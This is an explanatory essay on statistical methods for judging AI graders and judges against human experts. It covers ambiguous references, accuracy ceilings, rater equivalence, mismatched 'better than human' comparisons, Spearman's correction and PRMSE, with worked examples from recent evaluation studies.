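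For each GPQA question, two specialists who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the field tried to answer a question written by another specialist. Before any questions were filtered out, they chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. GPQA then reviewed all their responses and found that in about a quarter of the mismatches, the specialist had acknowledged or described their own mistake. Counting those mismatches as agreement adds about 0.25 × 35 = 9 percentage points, for an adjusted figure of 74%.

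GPQA treats this 74% as a rough estimate of the share of questions with one objectively correct answer. The other 26% includes wrong keys and ambiguous questions, but also mistakes that the specialists never recognised, since two people in the same subfield can know quite different things. The estimate can also be too high, because a specialist may choose the writer's answer for the wrong reason or when another answer is equally sound. Some of the specialists who conceded a mistake may also have deferred to the writer too readily. GPQA's design therefore identifies some expert error but does not separate ambiguity from reference error.

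Most AI evaluations on GPQA use Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The creators kept a question for Diamond if both expert validators chose the writer's answer, or if one did and the other had made a demonstrable mistake. Most of the non-experts also had to get it wrong. This filter removes many bad questions, but three matching answers are weak evidence that a question is unambiguous. On a question that divides experts 80/20, the writer and both validators would agree 52% of the time. The creators estimate that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions have one objectively correct answer, and guess that the share is near the top of that range.

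A flawed question can still have a single defensible answer. One of GPQA's physics questions misuses a technical term and contains a wrong coefficient, but a physicist could work out which option the writer intended from the conditions any correct answer must satisfy. Counting every flawed question as ambiguous would overstate how many questions are ambiguous.

A later audit, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), looked for suspicious patterns in models' answers and flagged 6 of 165 Diamond questions. Typically, weaker models answered these almost at random, while stronger models converged on an option the key marks as wrong. This could mean a bad key or a second defensible answer, but GPQA's writers deliberately included plausible wrong options, so the stronger models may simply have chosen one of those. The audit treated the key as correct because non-specialists could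 not reliably check it.

### Two experts grading an AI physicist

Grading studies add another difficulty, because experts can agree about the work but disagree about how severely to mark it. *HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent that measures quantum devices in a physics laboratory. A language model extracted 151 claims from the agent's records and split them into 561 statements. An expert who also supervised the project classified each statement as correct, partly correct, wrong or unverifiable.

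A second expert, who had run none of the sessions, graded 56 of the claims, comprising 212 statements. These were all the claims that stated a final verdict and 30% of the others. The two experts gave the same grade to 65% of the 145 statements they both graded, while Gomez and colleagues had predicted at least 70%. Weighted κ, a version of κ that penalises small differences less than large ones, was 0.38.

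The 65% agreement rate excludes every statement that either expert ruled unverifiable. The second expert ruled 51 statements unverifiable and the first ruled 24, but only eight statements were on both lists. If we count "unverifiable" as a fourth verdict, the experts agreed on 94 + 8 = 102 of the 212 statements, or 48%. The first expert had graded 32 of the second expert's 51 unverifiable statements as correct, so the exclusions removed real disagreements.

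The experts' notes help explain the difference. The first expert lowered grades when the data were poor, before considering the agent's reasoning, while the second graded the reasoning and noted the caveat that the agent should have given. On one claim, both thought the data were inadequate for the analysis, but the first ruled it wrong and the second partly correct. These look like two readings of the marking criteria. Other notes concern substantive points of physics, and those disagreements may come from a gap in one expert's knowledge. Gomez and colleagues report no second round of grading by the same expert, so we cannot say how many of the 51 disagreements were slips.

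The choice of expert also affected how convincing the study's main comparison looked. The study compared the agent with a full knowledge base to the agent with software tools only. On the shared subset, the first expert's grades put the worst session with the knowledge base well ahead of the best session without it, at 0.751 to 0.621. Under the second expert's grades the order was the same, but the scores were 0.804 and 0.802, a difference too small to mean much. Readers can see this because Gomez and colleagues reported the two experts' grades separately instead of averaging them.

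### Misleading agreement figures

A high agreement figure can also come from a generous definition of agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three biomedical experts answered a questionnaire about each of 24 cancer papers. At least two of the three agreed on 310 of 336 multiple-choice answers, or 92%. But at least two of three people always agree on a yes/no question, and with four equally likely options, two or more would match by chance 62.5% of the time. Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance, was only 0.34. The study also used other measures because one differing response has a large effect on α when there are so few raters. Neither the 92% nor the α shows whether the outvoted expert had made a mistake.

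Showing experts the reference answer can also make questions look less ambiguous than they are. The three auditors in *VIRA-Bench* saw each question together with its official answer. They judged whether the question was clear separately from whether the answer was correct, which is good practice because it distinguishes ambiguous questions from wrong official answers. Their agreement was high, with κ of 0.82 for clarity and 0.79 for correctness, and the audit removed only four items. But an expert who sees a plausible official answer may not think of the different answer they would have given without it. Having experts answer independently before this kind of review would be a stronger test.

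### What happens when researchers drop disputed items

Researchers who find disagreements often remove the disputed items or ask an adjudicator to settle them, and either choice can change the results dramatically. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected chatbot answers to medical questions and divided each answer into sections. Medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers marked the sections that contained factual errors. GPT-5, used as an automated judge, did the same.

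The annotators disagreed on 402 of the 1,741 sections in the main analysis. Cecil and Freedman then assembled a pool of 834 sections, mostly ones where annotators had disagreed with each other or with the automated judge. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers each adjudicated this pool separately. This produced three versions of the reference, and the automated judge's score depended heavily on which version it was compared with. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that the reference counts as errors, and recall is the share of the reference's errors that the judge flagged.

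| Reference | Sections | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous annotations only, disputes dropped | 1,339 | 2% | 83% |
| With medical experts' adjudication | 1,730 | 90% | 71% |
| With fact-checkers' adjudication | 1,688 | 90% | 80% |

Dropping the sections on which annotators disagreed made the judge look useless. Annotators usually overlooked errors, so they rarely all spotted the same one. Of the 1,339 sections on which they all agreed, only six were marked as errors. Dropping the others had removed almost every error that any annotator had found, and when the judge correctly flagged an error that everyone had missed, it counted as a false alarm.

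The adjudicated results are more informative, but they probably overstate the judge's accuracy. The adjudicators saw sections selected partly on the basis of the judge's own flags, so the reference could include errors that the judge found but not errors that everybody missed. The adjudicators also read the judge's comments before giving their final verdicts, and some changed their minds. When Cecil and Freedman ran the judge again without adding the new flags to the pool, its precision and recall were both lower.

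Adjudication did not produce agreement either. Two medical experts examined 114 of the sections and agreed on 81%. But they called so many sections erroneous that two people labelling at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 80% of the time, so α was 0.05. Two fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203 sections. Adjudicators saw only contested material, so we cannot infer from these figures how often they would agree on a random sample.

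Some of the apparent misses may reflect different instructions. Cecil and Freedman told the first annotators that verifying citations was not part of the task, but told the medical adjudicators that a nonexistent publication could count as a minor inaccuracy. An annotator who followed the instructions and ignored a made-up citation could therefore be marked as having missed an error under the adjudicated reference. Cecil and Freedman say that their design does not distinguish simple mistakes from true disagreement.

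### Keeping the original answers

The 200 reports illustrate the effect of the same choices when disagreement comes only from ambiguity. In the original version of the example, experts split evenly on the 60 ambiguous reports, so two experts would agree on about 30 of them and disagree on the rest.

| Treatment of the disputes | Reports scored | Expected matches | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
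| Use one expert's answers | 200 | 153 | 76.5% |
| Drop reports on which two experts differ | 170 | 139.5 | 82.1% |
| Adjudicator picks either answer with equal probability | 200 | 153 | 76.5% |
| Adjudicator picks the overseer's answer whenever it is defensible | 200 | 166.5 | 83.3% |

Dropping the disputed reports raises the score, but not to 90%, because the sample still includes the 30 ambiguous reports on which the experts happened to agree, with only one answer counted as correct. It also changes what the score measures, since the remaining reports are clearer overall than the original set. If the overseer makes more mistakes on ambiguous reports, dropping the disputed ones removes much of the evidence for this.

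An adjudicator who picks one of two defensible answers leaves the score at 76.5% but makes the reference look more authoritative. An adjudicator who sees the overseer's answer and leans toward it raises the score to 83.3%, even though the overseer's work hasn't changed. It is therefore better to hide the overseer's answers, ask the adjudicator why the experts differed, and allow the conclusion that both answers are defensible.

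The experts' original answers are still needed after adjudication. GPQA could report both 65% and 74% only because it kept the experts' first answers separate from the mistakes they later acknowledged. Researchers also need the first answers to estimate how often independent experts agree, because adjudication leaves one verdict per item and the experts would appear to agree on every item.

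## Estimating the highest score a faultless overseer could reach

Once researchers have independent answers from several experts, they can estimate the highest score a faultless overseer could reach. They must specify how that overseer chooses among defensible answers, because the choice affects its score on ambiguous items.

### Two ceilings

We assume for now that experts make no mistakes and that a randomly drawn expert supplies the reference answer to each item. As before, p(k) is the share of qualified experts who would give answer k.

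One kind of faultless overseer chooses among readings in the same proportions as experts do. On a given item, it gives answer k with probability p(k), and the reference is also k with probability p(k), so the two match with probability Σ p(k)². We call the average of this probability across items the typical-expert ceiling. It equals expert-expert agreement, because this overseer behaves like one more expert.

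Another kind of faultless overseer always gives the most common expert answer. It matches a randomly drawn expert with probability max p(k), the share of experts who give that answer. The average of this probability across items is the most-common-answer ceiling, the highest expected score any overseer can reach against such an expert.

The most-common-answer ceiling is always at least as high as the other ceiling, since Σ p(k)² ≤ max p(k) × Σ p(k) = max p(k). The two are equal when all the answers experts give to an item are equally common. The table shows both ceilings for the 200 reports, of which 140 have one defensible answer and 60 have two.

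| Split among experts on the 60 ambiguous reports | Typical-expert ceiling | Commonest-answer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 70/30 | 87.4% | 91.0% |
| 80/20 | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| 90/10 | 94.6% | 97.0% |

In the original example, experts split evenly, so both ceilings are 85%. Dividing the overseer's measured accuracy of 76.5% by 85% gives 90%, its true defensible-answer rate.

### What dividing by the ceiling assumes

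To see why dividing measured accuracy by the ceiling works, let a be the chance that the overseer gives a defensible answer to an item, and let c be the chance that a defensible answer from this overseer matches the reference. Measured accuracy is the average of a × c across items, and the ceiling is the average of c. If a is the same for every item, the division gives a.

If a varies between items, the division gives an average of a weighted by each item's c, so a report that divides experts 50/50 counts half as much as a clear one. The corrected figure therefore reflects the overseer's work on clear items more than its work on ambiguous ones.

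Recovering the defensible-answer rate in this way requires two assumptions:

- The overseer is equally accurate on clear and ambiguous items.
- The overseer chooses its readings independently of the reference, and in the proportions that the ceiling assumes.

Suppose the overseer still gives a defensible answer on 126 of the 140 clear reports (90%), but on only 36 of the 60 ambiguous ones (60%). It matches the reference on 126 + 18 = 144 of the 200 reports, so its measured accuracy is 72%. Dividing by the faultless overseer's 85% gives 84.7%, but the true rate is (126 + 36) ÷ 200 = 81%. The corrected rate is 5.3 points below the overseer's 90% on clear reports, when the real shortfall is 9 points.

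An overseer could plausibly make more mistakes on reports that experts read in different ways, because those reports may also be hard to assess under any one reading. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each turn of a conversation and found that an AI judge matched the winning label more often when the annotators agreed more. The paper treats disagreement as a measure of difficulty. But even a faultless judge would match contested labels less often, so this result does not show that the judge made more mistakes on contested turns.

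A researcher who knows which items are ambiguous can correct each group separately. In this example, the overseer matches the reference on 126 of 140 clear reports (90%) and 18 of 60 ambiguous ones (30%), and dividing the ambiguous rate by ½ corrects it to 60%. Weighting the two groups by size gives 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%, which is the overseer's true accuracy. In practice, small panels of experts will put some ambiguous items in the clear group, so correcting the groups separately removes only part of the bias.

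**Dependent readings.** In the original example, an overseer that always chose the expert's reading would have a measured accuracy of 90%, and one that always chose the other reading would have 63%. Dividing these by 85% gives 106% and 74%, although both overseers have a defensible-answer rate of 90%. The 106% is obviously wrong, but a researcher could not tell from the calculation that the 74% is wrong too.

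Using a single expert for the whole study can cause the same problem. The expert in the earlier example always named the most clear-cut flaw, although 70% of experts would have named the most damaging one. Overseers 1 and 2 scored 65.7% and 71.1% against that expert. Dividing these scores by the typical-expert ceiling of 87.4% gives 75.2% and 81.4%, when both should be 90%. The correction fails because the ceiling describes a randomly drawn expert, while this expert had the same preferences on every item.

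Resnick, Kong and colleagues argue in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that it is generally unsafe to assume that a classifier's errors are unrelated to those of the people who labelled the data. Suppose 90 of 100 reference labels are right. An overseer that is always right would match 90 of them. So would one that repeats all 10 wrong labels and gets 80 of the other 90 items right. Dividing each one's measured accuracy by a 90% ceiling would give both a perfect score, though the second is wrong on a fifth of the items.

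The choice between the two ceilings matters when experts favour one answer. In the next table, experts split 80/20 on the 60 ambiguous reports, and every overseer gives a defensible answer 90% of the time.

| Which defensible answer the overseer gives | Measured accuracy | Divided by 90.4% | Divided by 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses as experts do | 81.4% | 90.0% | 86.6% |
| Always the commoner one | 84.6% | 93.6% | 90.0% |
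| Always the rarer one | 68.4% | 75.7% | 72.8% |

Neither ceiling works for the overseer in the last row, whose own ceiling is only 76%. When an overseer is equally accurate on all items, dividing by the ceiling based on the most common answer gives the true rate or something lower, because no overseer's own ceiling is higher than that one. Researchers with several experts per item can also check which answers the overseer tends to give and choose the ceiling accordingly. Either way, the ceiling is an estimate, and its sampling error carries over into the corrected figure.

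### Why expert-expert agreement is not an upper bound

An overseer can agree with an expert more often than another expert does, so expert-expert agreement is not the maximum score that researchers often take it to be. In the 80/20 example, two experts agree on 90.4% of the reports, while an overseer that always gives the most common answer matches a single expert on 94%. Two experts agree less often because either of them may give the rarer answer, whereas this overseer never does.

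An overseer can exceed the supposed limit without being faultless. If it gives the most common defensible answer on 97% of reports of each kind and is wrong on the rest, it scores 0.97 × 94% = 91.2%.

Mistakes by the experts have a similar effect. Suppose experts split evenly on the ambiguous reports, as in the original example, but each also makes mistakes on 5% of reports. If we ignore the rare cases in which two wrong answers coincide, two experts agree on 0.95² × 85% = 76.7% of reports. A faultless overseer would match the expert reference on 0.95 × 85% = 80.8%, because only one expert's mistakes lower the agreement.

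Using expert-expert agreement as the ceiling would therefore overcorrect. The overseer with a 90% defensible-answer rate would have a measured accuracy of 0.95 × 76.5% = 72.7%, and dividing that by the 76.7% agreement between experts gives 94.7%. This is the overseer's accuracy relative to an expert's (90 ÷ 95), which may be useful but is not its defensible-answer rate. Researchers can calculate the higher ceiling if they estimate how often experts make mistakes, for example by giving experts the same items twice.

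Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), searched language-processing research for the origin of the supposed limit. With the help of a professional search service, they found six papers that stated it explicitly and no source that established it. The service also reviewed about 100 papers that reported both a system's score and the agreement between annotators. Six of these contained counterexamples, 20 systems in all, with a median agreement of 0.75 and a median score of 0.836.

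This shows that machines have exceeded agreement between people in published work, but not how often, because Boguslav and Cohen selected papers with that result. Some of the comparisons are also uneven, since systems were usually scored with F1, which combines precision and recall, while agreement was often measured with κ. Boguslav and Cohen point out that the two are equivalent when chance agreement is close to zero, as it is when people mark phrases in a long text. This does not apply to tasks such as deciding whether a speaker is lying, which is also on their list.

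They argue that the 20 results are unlikely to be noise, because scores and agreement rise together (a rank correlation of 0.81). This is weak support, because two numbers that can't exceed 1 will tend to rise together anyway if we keep only the cases in which the first is larger than the second.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) illustrate the reason with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. The first simulation had two annotators who gave yes/no labels. For both annotators, the chance of a yes depended in the same way on one number attached to each item. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and a simple statistical model learned from these labels. Both annotators then labelled 100 new items, and the researchers compared the model with each annotator.

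Over 100 repetitions, the model had an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators, who scored only 0.58 against each other. The model had learned which label was more likely for each item and always gave it, while the annotators sometimes gave the less likely one. The two ceilings defined above predict almost the same result, since for items like these we calculate a typical-expert ceiling of about 59% and a most-common-answer ceiling of about 67.5%.

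Richie and colleagues then varied four conditions: how much the annotators' thresholds for answering yes differed, how consistent each annotator was, whether the model lacked information that the annotators used, and whether the model's answers were noisy. The model's average F1 was higher than the annotators' agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions the model lacked some of the annotators' information, and in seven of them it was also noisy. Differences between the annotators' thresholds helped the model, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

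The count of 46 depends on which conditions the researchers chose to simulate, so it does not measure how common the result is in practice. The model had also learned from the same annotators who later tested it. An overseer that has not seen the experts' answers has less chance to learn which reading they prefer, so it may fall well short of expert-expert agreement even if all its answers are sound.

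### Leaving one expert out

Two experts per item are enough for an unbiased estimate of expert-expert agreement, but the ceiling set by the most common answer is harder to estimate. The share of a small panel that gave the most common answer is much too high an estimate. If two experts answer an item on which the profession is split 50/50, they agree half the time, giving a share of 100%, and differ half the time, giving a share of 50%, so the average is 75% although the true figure is 50%. With five experts, the average is still about 69%.

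The error arises because the same answers determine which response is commonest and how common it is. Leaving one expert out avoids this:

1. Set aside one expert's answers to serve as the reference.
2. For each item, find the commonest answer among the remaining experts, breaking ties at random.
3. Record how often this answer matches the expert who was set aside.
4. Repeat with each expert set aside in turn, and average the results.

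For the 200 reports with an 80/20 split, the expected results are as follows.

| Experts whose answers are combined | Match with the expert set aside |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.4% |
| 3 | 92.1% |
| 5 | 93.0% |
| 9 | 93.6% |
| No limit | 94.0% |

With one expert set aside and one on the panel, the method gives expert-expert agreement. Adding a second expert to the panel doesn't change the expected estimate, because breaking ties at random is no better than following either expert. As the panel grows, the estimate approaches the ceiling for always giving the most common answer. It approaches from below because a small panel sometimes picks a rarer answer. The estimate is therefore a score that we know is attainable but that an overseer can still beat. In a study with four experts (one set aside and three combined), the expected estimate would be 92.1%, about two points below the true ceiling.

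The estimate also correctly falls when the expert who was set aside makes a slip, because that slip would lower a faultless overseer's score too. Slips by the other experts usually don't change a panel's majority, at least when the panel has three or more members and the item is clear.

For graded scores, the corresponding ceiling on a correlation is the square root of the reference's reliability.

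### How many experts an overseer is worth

In the table above, an overseer that matches single experts on 93% of the reports predicts an expert's answer as well as the combined answer of five other experts does. Resnick and colleagues would say this overseer has a rater equivalence of five. They define rater equivalence as the size of the smallest panel whose combined judgment scores at least as well as the overseer. They call the rising series of panel scores a power curve, and draw straight lines between whole panel sizes. A rater equivalence of 1.96 means a panel that has two members for 96% of the items and one member for the rest.

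The measure is useful when the practical alternative to the overseer is a panel of people. It gives a manager a number to set against the cost of hiring them. Resnick and colleagues applied it to three earlier sets of data, using ordinary raters:

- For a classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, the rater equivalence was 7.63.
- A classifier that predicted whether people would find news events credible scored only 0.48, worse than asking one person.
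- Votes on the website Reddit, used to predict which of two images people prefer, scored 2.39. Most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes, yet the votes told the researchers less than a poll of three people would have.

These figures depend on how the predictions were scored and calibrated. In all three cases, the classifier and the panels had to give probabilities and were penalized heavily for confident mistakes. The Wikipedia figure was 4.24 before the researchers adjusted the classifier's probabilities to match observed frequencies. The interval around 7.63 is wide because the curve is nearly flat there, where a seventh or eighth rater adds little.

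The way the panel combines its answers matters even more, because combining them badly makes the overseer look better. Resnick and colleagues used a method that learns from the whole dataset how much a given pattern of votes reveals about the next person's answer. When they instead used the share of votes for each image as the panel's probability, the figure for Reddit rose from 2.39 to 11.41, even though the votes were no more informative. Panels of one or two people were now giving near-certain probabilities and being heavily penalized for them, so it took far more people to match the same score.

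A small expert panel also limits what researchers can measure. With three experts, one has to serve as the reference, so if an overseer beats the other two combined, researchers can report only that it is worth at least two experts.

Rater equivalence measures how well an overseer predicts experts' answers, not how often it is right. The overseer that gave the most common defensible answer on 97% of the reports and was wrong on the other 3% scored 91.2%. On the power curve for our example, that score is equivalent to about 2.5 experts, even though those experts never make a mistake. Its rater equivalence is high because it usually picks the defensible answer that experts give most often.

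Resnick and colleagues say their approach suits tasks on which people's differing judgments are all valid, and tasks on which it is worse to get an obvious case wrong than a borderline one. If each item has a correct answer and every mistake matters equally, they advise researchers to obtain the correct answers for at least a sample, because no panel of fixed size is guaranteed to rank two classifiers correctly. They think there is usually some way to check the answers on such tasks. Oversight research may be an exception, since its long-term concern is work that nobody can easily check.

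### False "better than human" results

Most of these comparisons used one expert at a time as the reference, but many studies combine several experts' answers, which removes some of their individual quirks and makes the reference easier to match. In an example from Resnick and colleagues, if 60% of people would label each item "yes", a classifier that always answers "yes" matches an individual 60% of the time but would score almost 100% against the majority vote of a very large panel.

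A study can use a combined reference if it scores everyone against it. The problem arises when it scores the overseer against the panel but the experts against each other. Suppose experts never make mistakes but split 80/20 on the ambiguous reports, while an overseer always prefers the more common reading but errs on 7% of reports of each kind.

| Reference | Overseer | One expert |
|---|---|---|
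| Another single expert | 87.4% | 90.4% |
| Majority of five other experts | 91.4% | 93.0% |

The expert does better in each row. But researchers who report the overseer's 91.4% against the panel and the experts' 90.4% against each other would conclude that the overseer is better than a human expert.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found this reversal in real data. Part of their study covered 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five language models rated each answer for task quality (whether it met the task's requirements), natural language and unsupported content. The table gives the average correlations.

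| What they rated | Models with the average of three people | Models with one person | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.519 | 0.418 | 0.474 |
| Natural language | 0.273 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Unsupported content | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.364 |

On task quality, a like-for-like comparison (0.418 against 0.474) puts the models' agreement with people 12% below people's agreement with each other. The mismatched comparison (0.519 against 0.474) would put the models ahead. On the other two measures, the models fall short in both comparisons, but the gap looks much smaller in the mismatched one.

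To compare models and people against a combined reference, Mukherjee and colleagues set aside one rater at a time and used the average of the other two as the reference for both that rater and the models. Including the rater in the average would give them credit for agreeing with themselves. The study reports the results as angles, which convert back to correlations of about 0.49 for the models and 0.55 for the raters on task quality, again a gap of about 12%.

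Even in the matched comparison, the best of the five models did slightly better than the raters on task quality, though picking the best of five after seeing the results biases its result upward. Averaging the models' scores also helped. The average of all five seemed to beat people on all three measures in the mismatched comparison, but with a matched reference it beat them only on task quality, where it had the advantage of combining five sets of scores against one person's.

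Mismatched comparisons still appear in current work. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares three automated judges with the combined labels of five experts, but compares the experts with each other in pairs. For the judge that detects memorised answers, κ was 0.77, within the experts' pairwise range of 0.62 to 0.88. The paper concludes that the judges agree with the experts about as well as the experts agree among themselves. That may well be right, because the judges' agreement with individual experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.88. These figures can be compared directly with the experts' pairwise agreement, though separate figures for each judge would be better.

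*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, had two people label each of 90 responses and compared its automated judge with one person at a time. The judge's agreement with people can therefore be compared directly with their agreement with each other. The judge matched the human label in 86.7% of 180 comparisons. Its κ of 0.71 was within 0.05 of the κ between the human labellers, and with only 90 responses, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

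## Correcting correlations and graded scores

Many grading studies collect marks instead of right-or-wrong verdicts and report the correlation between the overseer's marks and an expert's. The correlation is 1 when the two sets of marks rise and fall together exactly. If the expert marks inconsistently, the correlation drops even when the overseer makes no mistakes, so these studies also need a ceiling, but with a different formula from those used for matching answers.

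### Spearman's correction

The psychologist Charles Spearman published the standard correction in 1904, and Del Giudice (2024), in *Disattenuation magic*, presents it alongside its modern form. It starts from a simple model of an expert's mark:

observed mark H = true score T + error E.

The true score is the average mark a report would get from a very large number of equally qualified experts. The error is anything else that affected this particular mark, such as a lapse of attention. The model assumes that errors average zero and are unrelated to both the true scores and the overseer's marks, M. The correction then takes three steps:

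1. Errors are unrelated to true scores, so the variances add up: Var(H) = Var(T) + Var(E). Reliability is the share that comes from true scores, R = Var(T) ÷ Var(H).
2. Errors are unrelated to the overseer's marks, so those marks have the same covariance with H as with T.
3. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations. The standard deviation of T is √R times that of H, so corr(M, H) = corr(M, T) × √R.

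An overseer whose marks follow the true scores perfectly would therefore have an expected correlation of √R with the expert. Dividing the observed correlation by this ceiling estimates the overseer's correlation with the true scores. If the observed correlation is 0.56 and the reliability is 0.64, the ceiling is √0.64 = 0.80 and the corrected correlation is 0.56 ÷ 0.80 = 0.70.

To estimate the reliability, R, researchers can have two experts mark the same reports independently. If the experts' errors are unrelated and equally large, the correlation between their marks is R. The ceiling is therefore the square root of the expert-expert correlation. A researcher who divided 0.56 by the expert-expert correlation of 0.64, rather than by its square root of 0.8, would report 0.875 instead of 0.70.

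Under the model, an overseer that agrees with an expert as well as a second expert does is as accurate as one expert and could still improve. Its observed correlation would be 0.64 and its corrected correlation 0.80, and a single expert's marks also correlate with the true scores at √0.64 = 0.80.

### Why only the expert's side needs correcting

Spearman's formula corrects for unreliability in both sets of scores by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. That suits a psychologist who wants to know how two traits are related but has only imperfect tests of them. In oversight research, however, the overseer's inconsistency is one of the faults being measured. If a language model gives the same report 6 on one run and 8 on the next, that variation affects anyone who relies on a single run.

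Correcting for an overseer's own unreliability can rank the wrong overseer first. Suppose Overseer X gives a report the same mark on every run, while Overseer Y's marks on two runs correlate at 0.64. The expert's reliability is 0.64, as before.

| | Observed correlation | Corrected for the expert only | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer X | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Overseer Y | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

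The last column estimates how well Y would do if someone averaged its marks over very many runs. If people will use Y this way, researchers can average several runs and test the result directly.

When overseers are tested against the same reference, correcting only for the expert divides all their correlations by the same number, so it cannot change their ranking. The correction matters when researchers state how good an overseer is or compare results from studies with different experts.

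### Averaging several experts

Averaging the marks of k experts leaves the variance of the true scores unchanged and divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the average is therefore

R_k = kR ÷ (1 + (k − 1)R),

which is known as the Spearman–Brown formula. For three experts with a reliability of 0.64 each, it gives 1.92 ÷ 2.28 = 0.84, and the ceiling rises to 0.92. The table follows one overseer, whose correlation with the true scores is 0.70 throughout.

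| Experts averaged | Reliability | Ceiling | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.68 |

The overseer seems to improve from 0.56 to 0.64, but only the reference has changed. The correction must therefore use the reliability of the study's own reference. Dividing the three-expert figure of 0.64 by the single-expert ceiling of 0.80 would give 0.80, which is too high.

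The ratings that Mukherjee and colleagues collected in Indian languages illustrate the formula. On task quality, people's ratings correlated at 0.474 with each other, which gives a ceiling of 0.69 for one person's ratings and 0.85 for the average of three. The models' correlations with these two references were 0.418 and 0.519, and dividing each by its ceiling gives 0.61. The two results will agree whenever the raters' marks are about equally spread, whether or not the differences between raters are random errors, so the agreement confirms only that each ceiling fits its reference.

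### Comparing marks with estimated true scores

A correlation does not show whether an overseer is too harsh or too lenient. If it gave every report half a point more, the correlation would stay the same. Automated essay scoring has a measure that takes this into account, the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE):

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared difference between M and T) ÷ Var(T).

A value of 1 means that the overseer's marks equal the true scores. A value of 0 means that they are no closer to the true scores than giving every report the average mark would be. Nobody can observe T for a single report, but researchers can estimate both parts of the fraction if a second expert marks a random subset of the reports:

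1. Average the squared differences between the two experts' marks and halve the result. This estimates the error variance.
2. Subtract the error variance from the variance of the experts' marks to get Var(T).
3. Subtract the error variance from the average squared difference between the overseer's marks and a single expert's to get the overseer's mean squared difference from the true scores.

Suppose the experts' marks have a variance of 1.00 and the squared differences between two experts average 0.72. The error variance is half of that, 0.36, so Var(T) is 1.00 − 0.36 = 0.64 and the reliability is again 0.64. If the overseer's squared differences from one expert average 0.686, its mean squared difference from the true scores is 0.686 − 0.36 = 0.326. PRMSE is 1 − 0.326 ÷ 0.64 = 0.49.

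The PRMSE here is 0.49, the square of the corrected correlation of 0.70, because this overseer's marks have the right average and spread. If it marked every report half a point higher, its mean squared difference would rise by 0.25 and PRMSE would fall to 0.10, but the corrected correlation would still be 0.70.

*Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems in the presence of label noise* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) tested PRMSE on simulated marks for 10,000 responses whose true scores were known. The simulation included 25 scoring systems of varying quality and four groups of raters. The average correlation between raters in the same group ranged from 0.40 in one group to 0.80 in another. One system explained 80% of the variance in the true scores (R² = 0.80). Measured against the average of two raters, its R² ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 depending on the raters, while its PRMSE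 stayed between 0.76 and 0.82.

They then tested each system against a different pair of raters, as happens when separate studies use separate data. PRMSE ranked the systems correctly, but the usual measures did not. Subtracting the human-machine correlation from the human-human one, a common way to allow for differences in rater quality, also failed, ranking some nearly perfect systems below mediocre ones.

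The simulated raters' errors were random and independent, as the formula assumes. The results therefore show that PRMSE works when its assumptions hold, but not how often real experts satisfy them. Loukina and colleagues leave open how it performs when some responses are harder to mark consistently than others. They recommend having two people mark at least 1,000 responses, or perhaps 500 if the raters' correlation is above 0.65. With only 100 double-marked responses and raters who correlated at 0.40, some PRMSE values were around 1.6, although the quantity it estimates cannot exceed 1.

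In *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four commercial language models mark pupils' answers from a Massachusetts state test, and evaluated the marks with PRMSE and a weighted κ. They found substantial agreement with human markers in mathematics and science, especially for the larger models, and mixed results in English. They also cite earlier work on short answers in which models given no worked examples had a PRMSE of −0.62. A negative value means that giving everyone the average mark would have been more accurate.

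Differences in severity can be large. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 AI judge set-ups with workers who rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. On a nine-point scale, Claude Opus 4.7 scored the responses 3.23 points lower than the workers on average, and a fine-tuned model scored them 1.21 points higher. The two models matched the workers' ordering of the responses almost equally well. Yet Opus rated 3% of the responses acceptable, the fine-tuned model about 90%, and the workers 61%. Random errors in the workers' ratings should not shift the average, so correcting for unreliability cannot account for these gaps.

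### Ceilings in three recent studies

Three studies from 2026 report a reliability and correctly report its square root as the ceiling, but their references differ greatly in quality.

| Study | Reference | Reliability | Square root | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson and colleagues | Average of about 7 ratings per photograph | 0.525 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Lyu and Thompson | Workers' average rating per occupation | 0.093 | 0.30 | 0.25 (fine-tuned model) |
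| Uehara | Average of about 80 trained raters | 0.979 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

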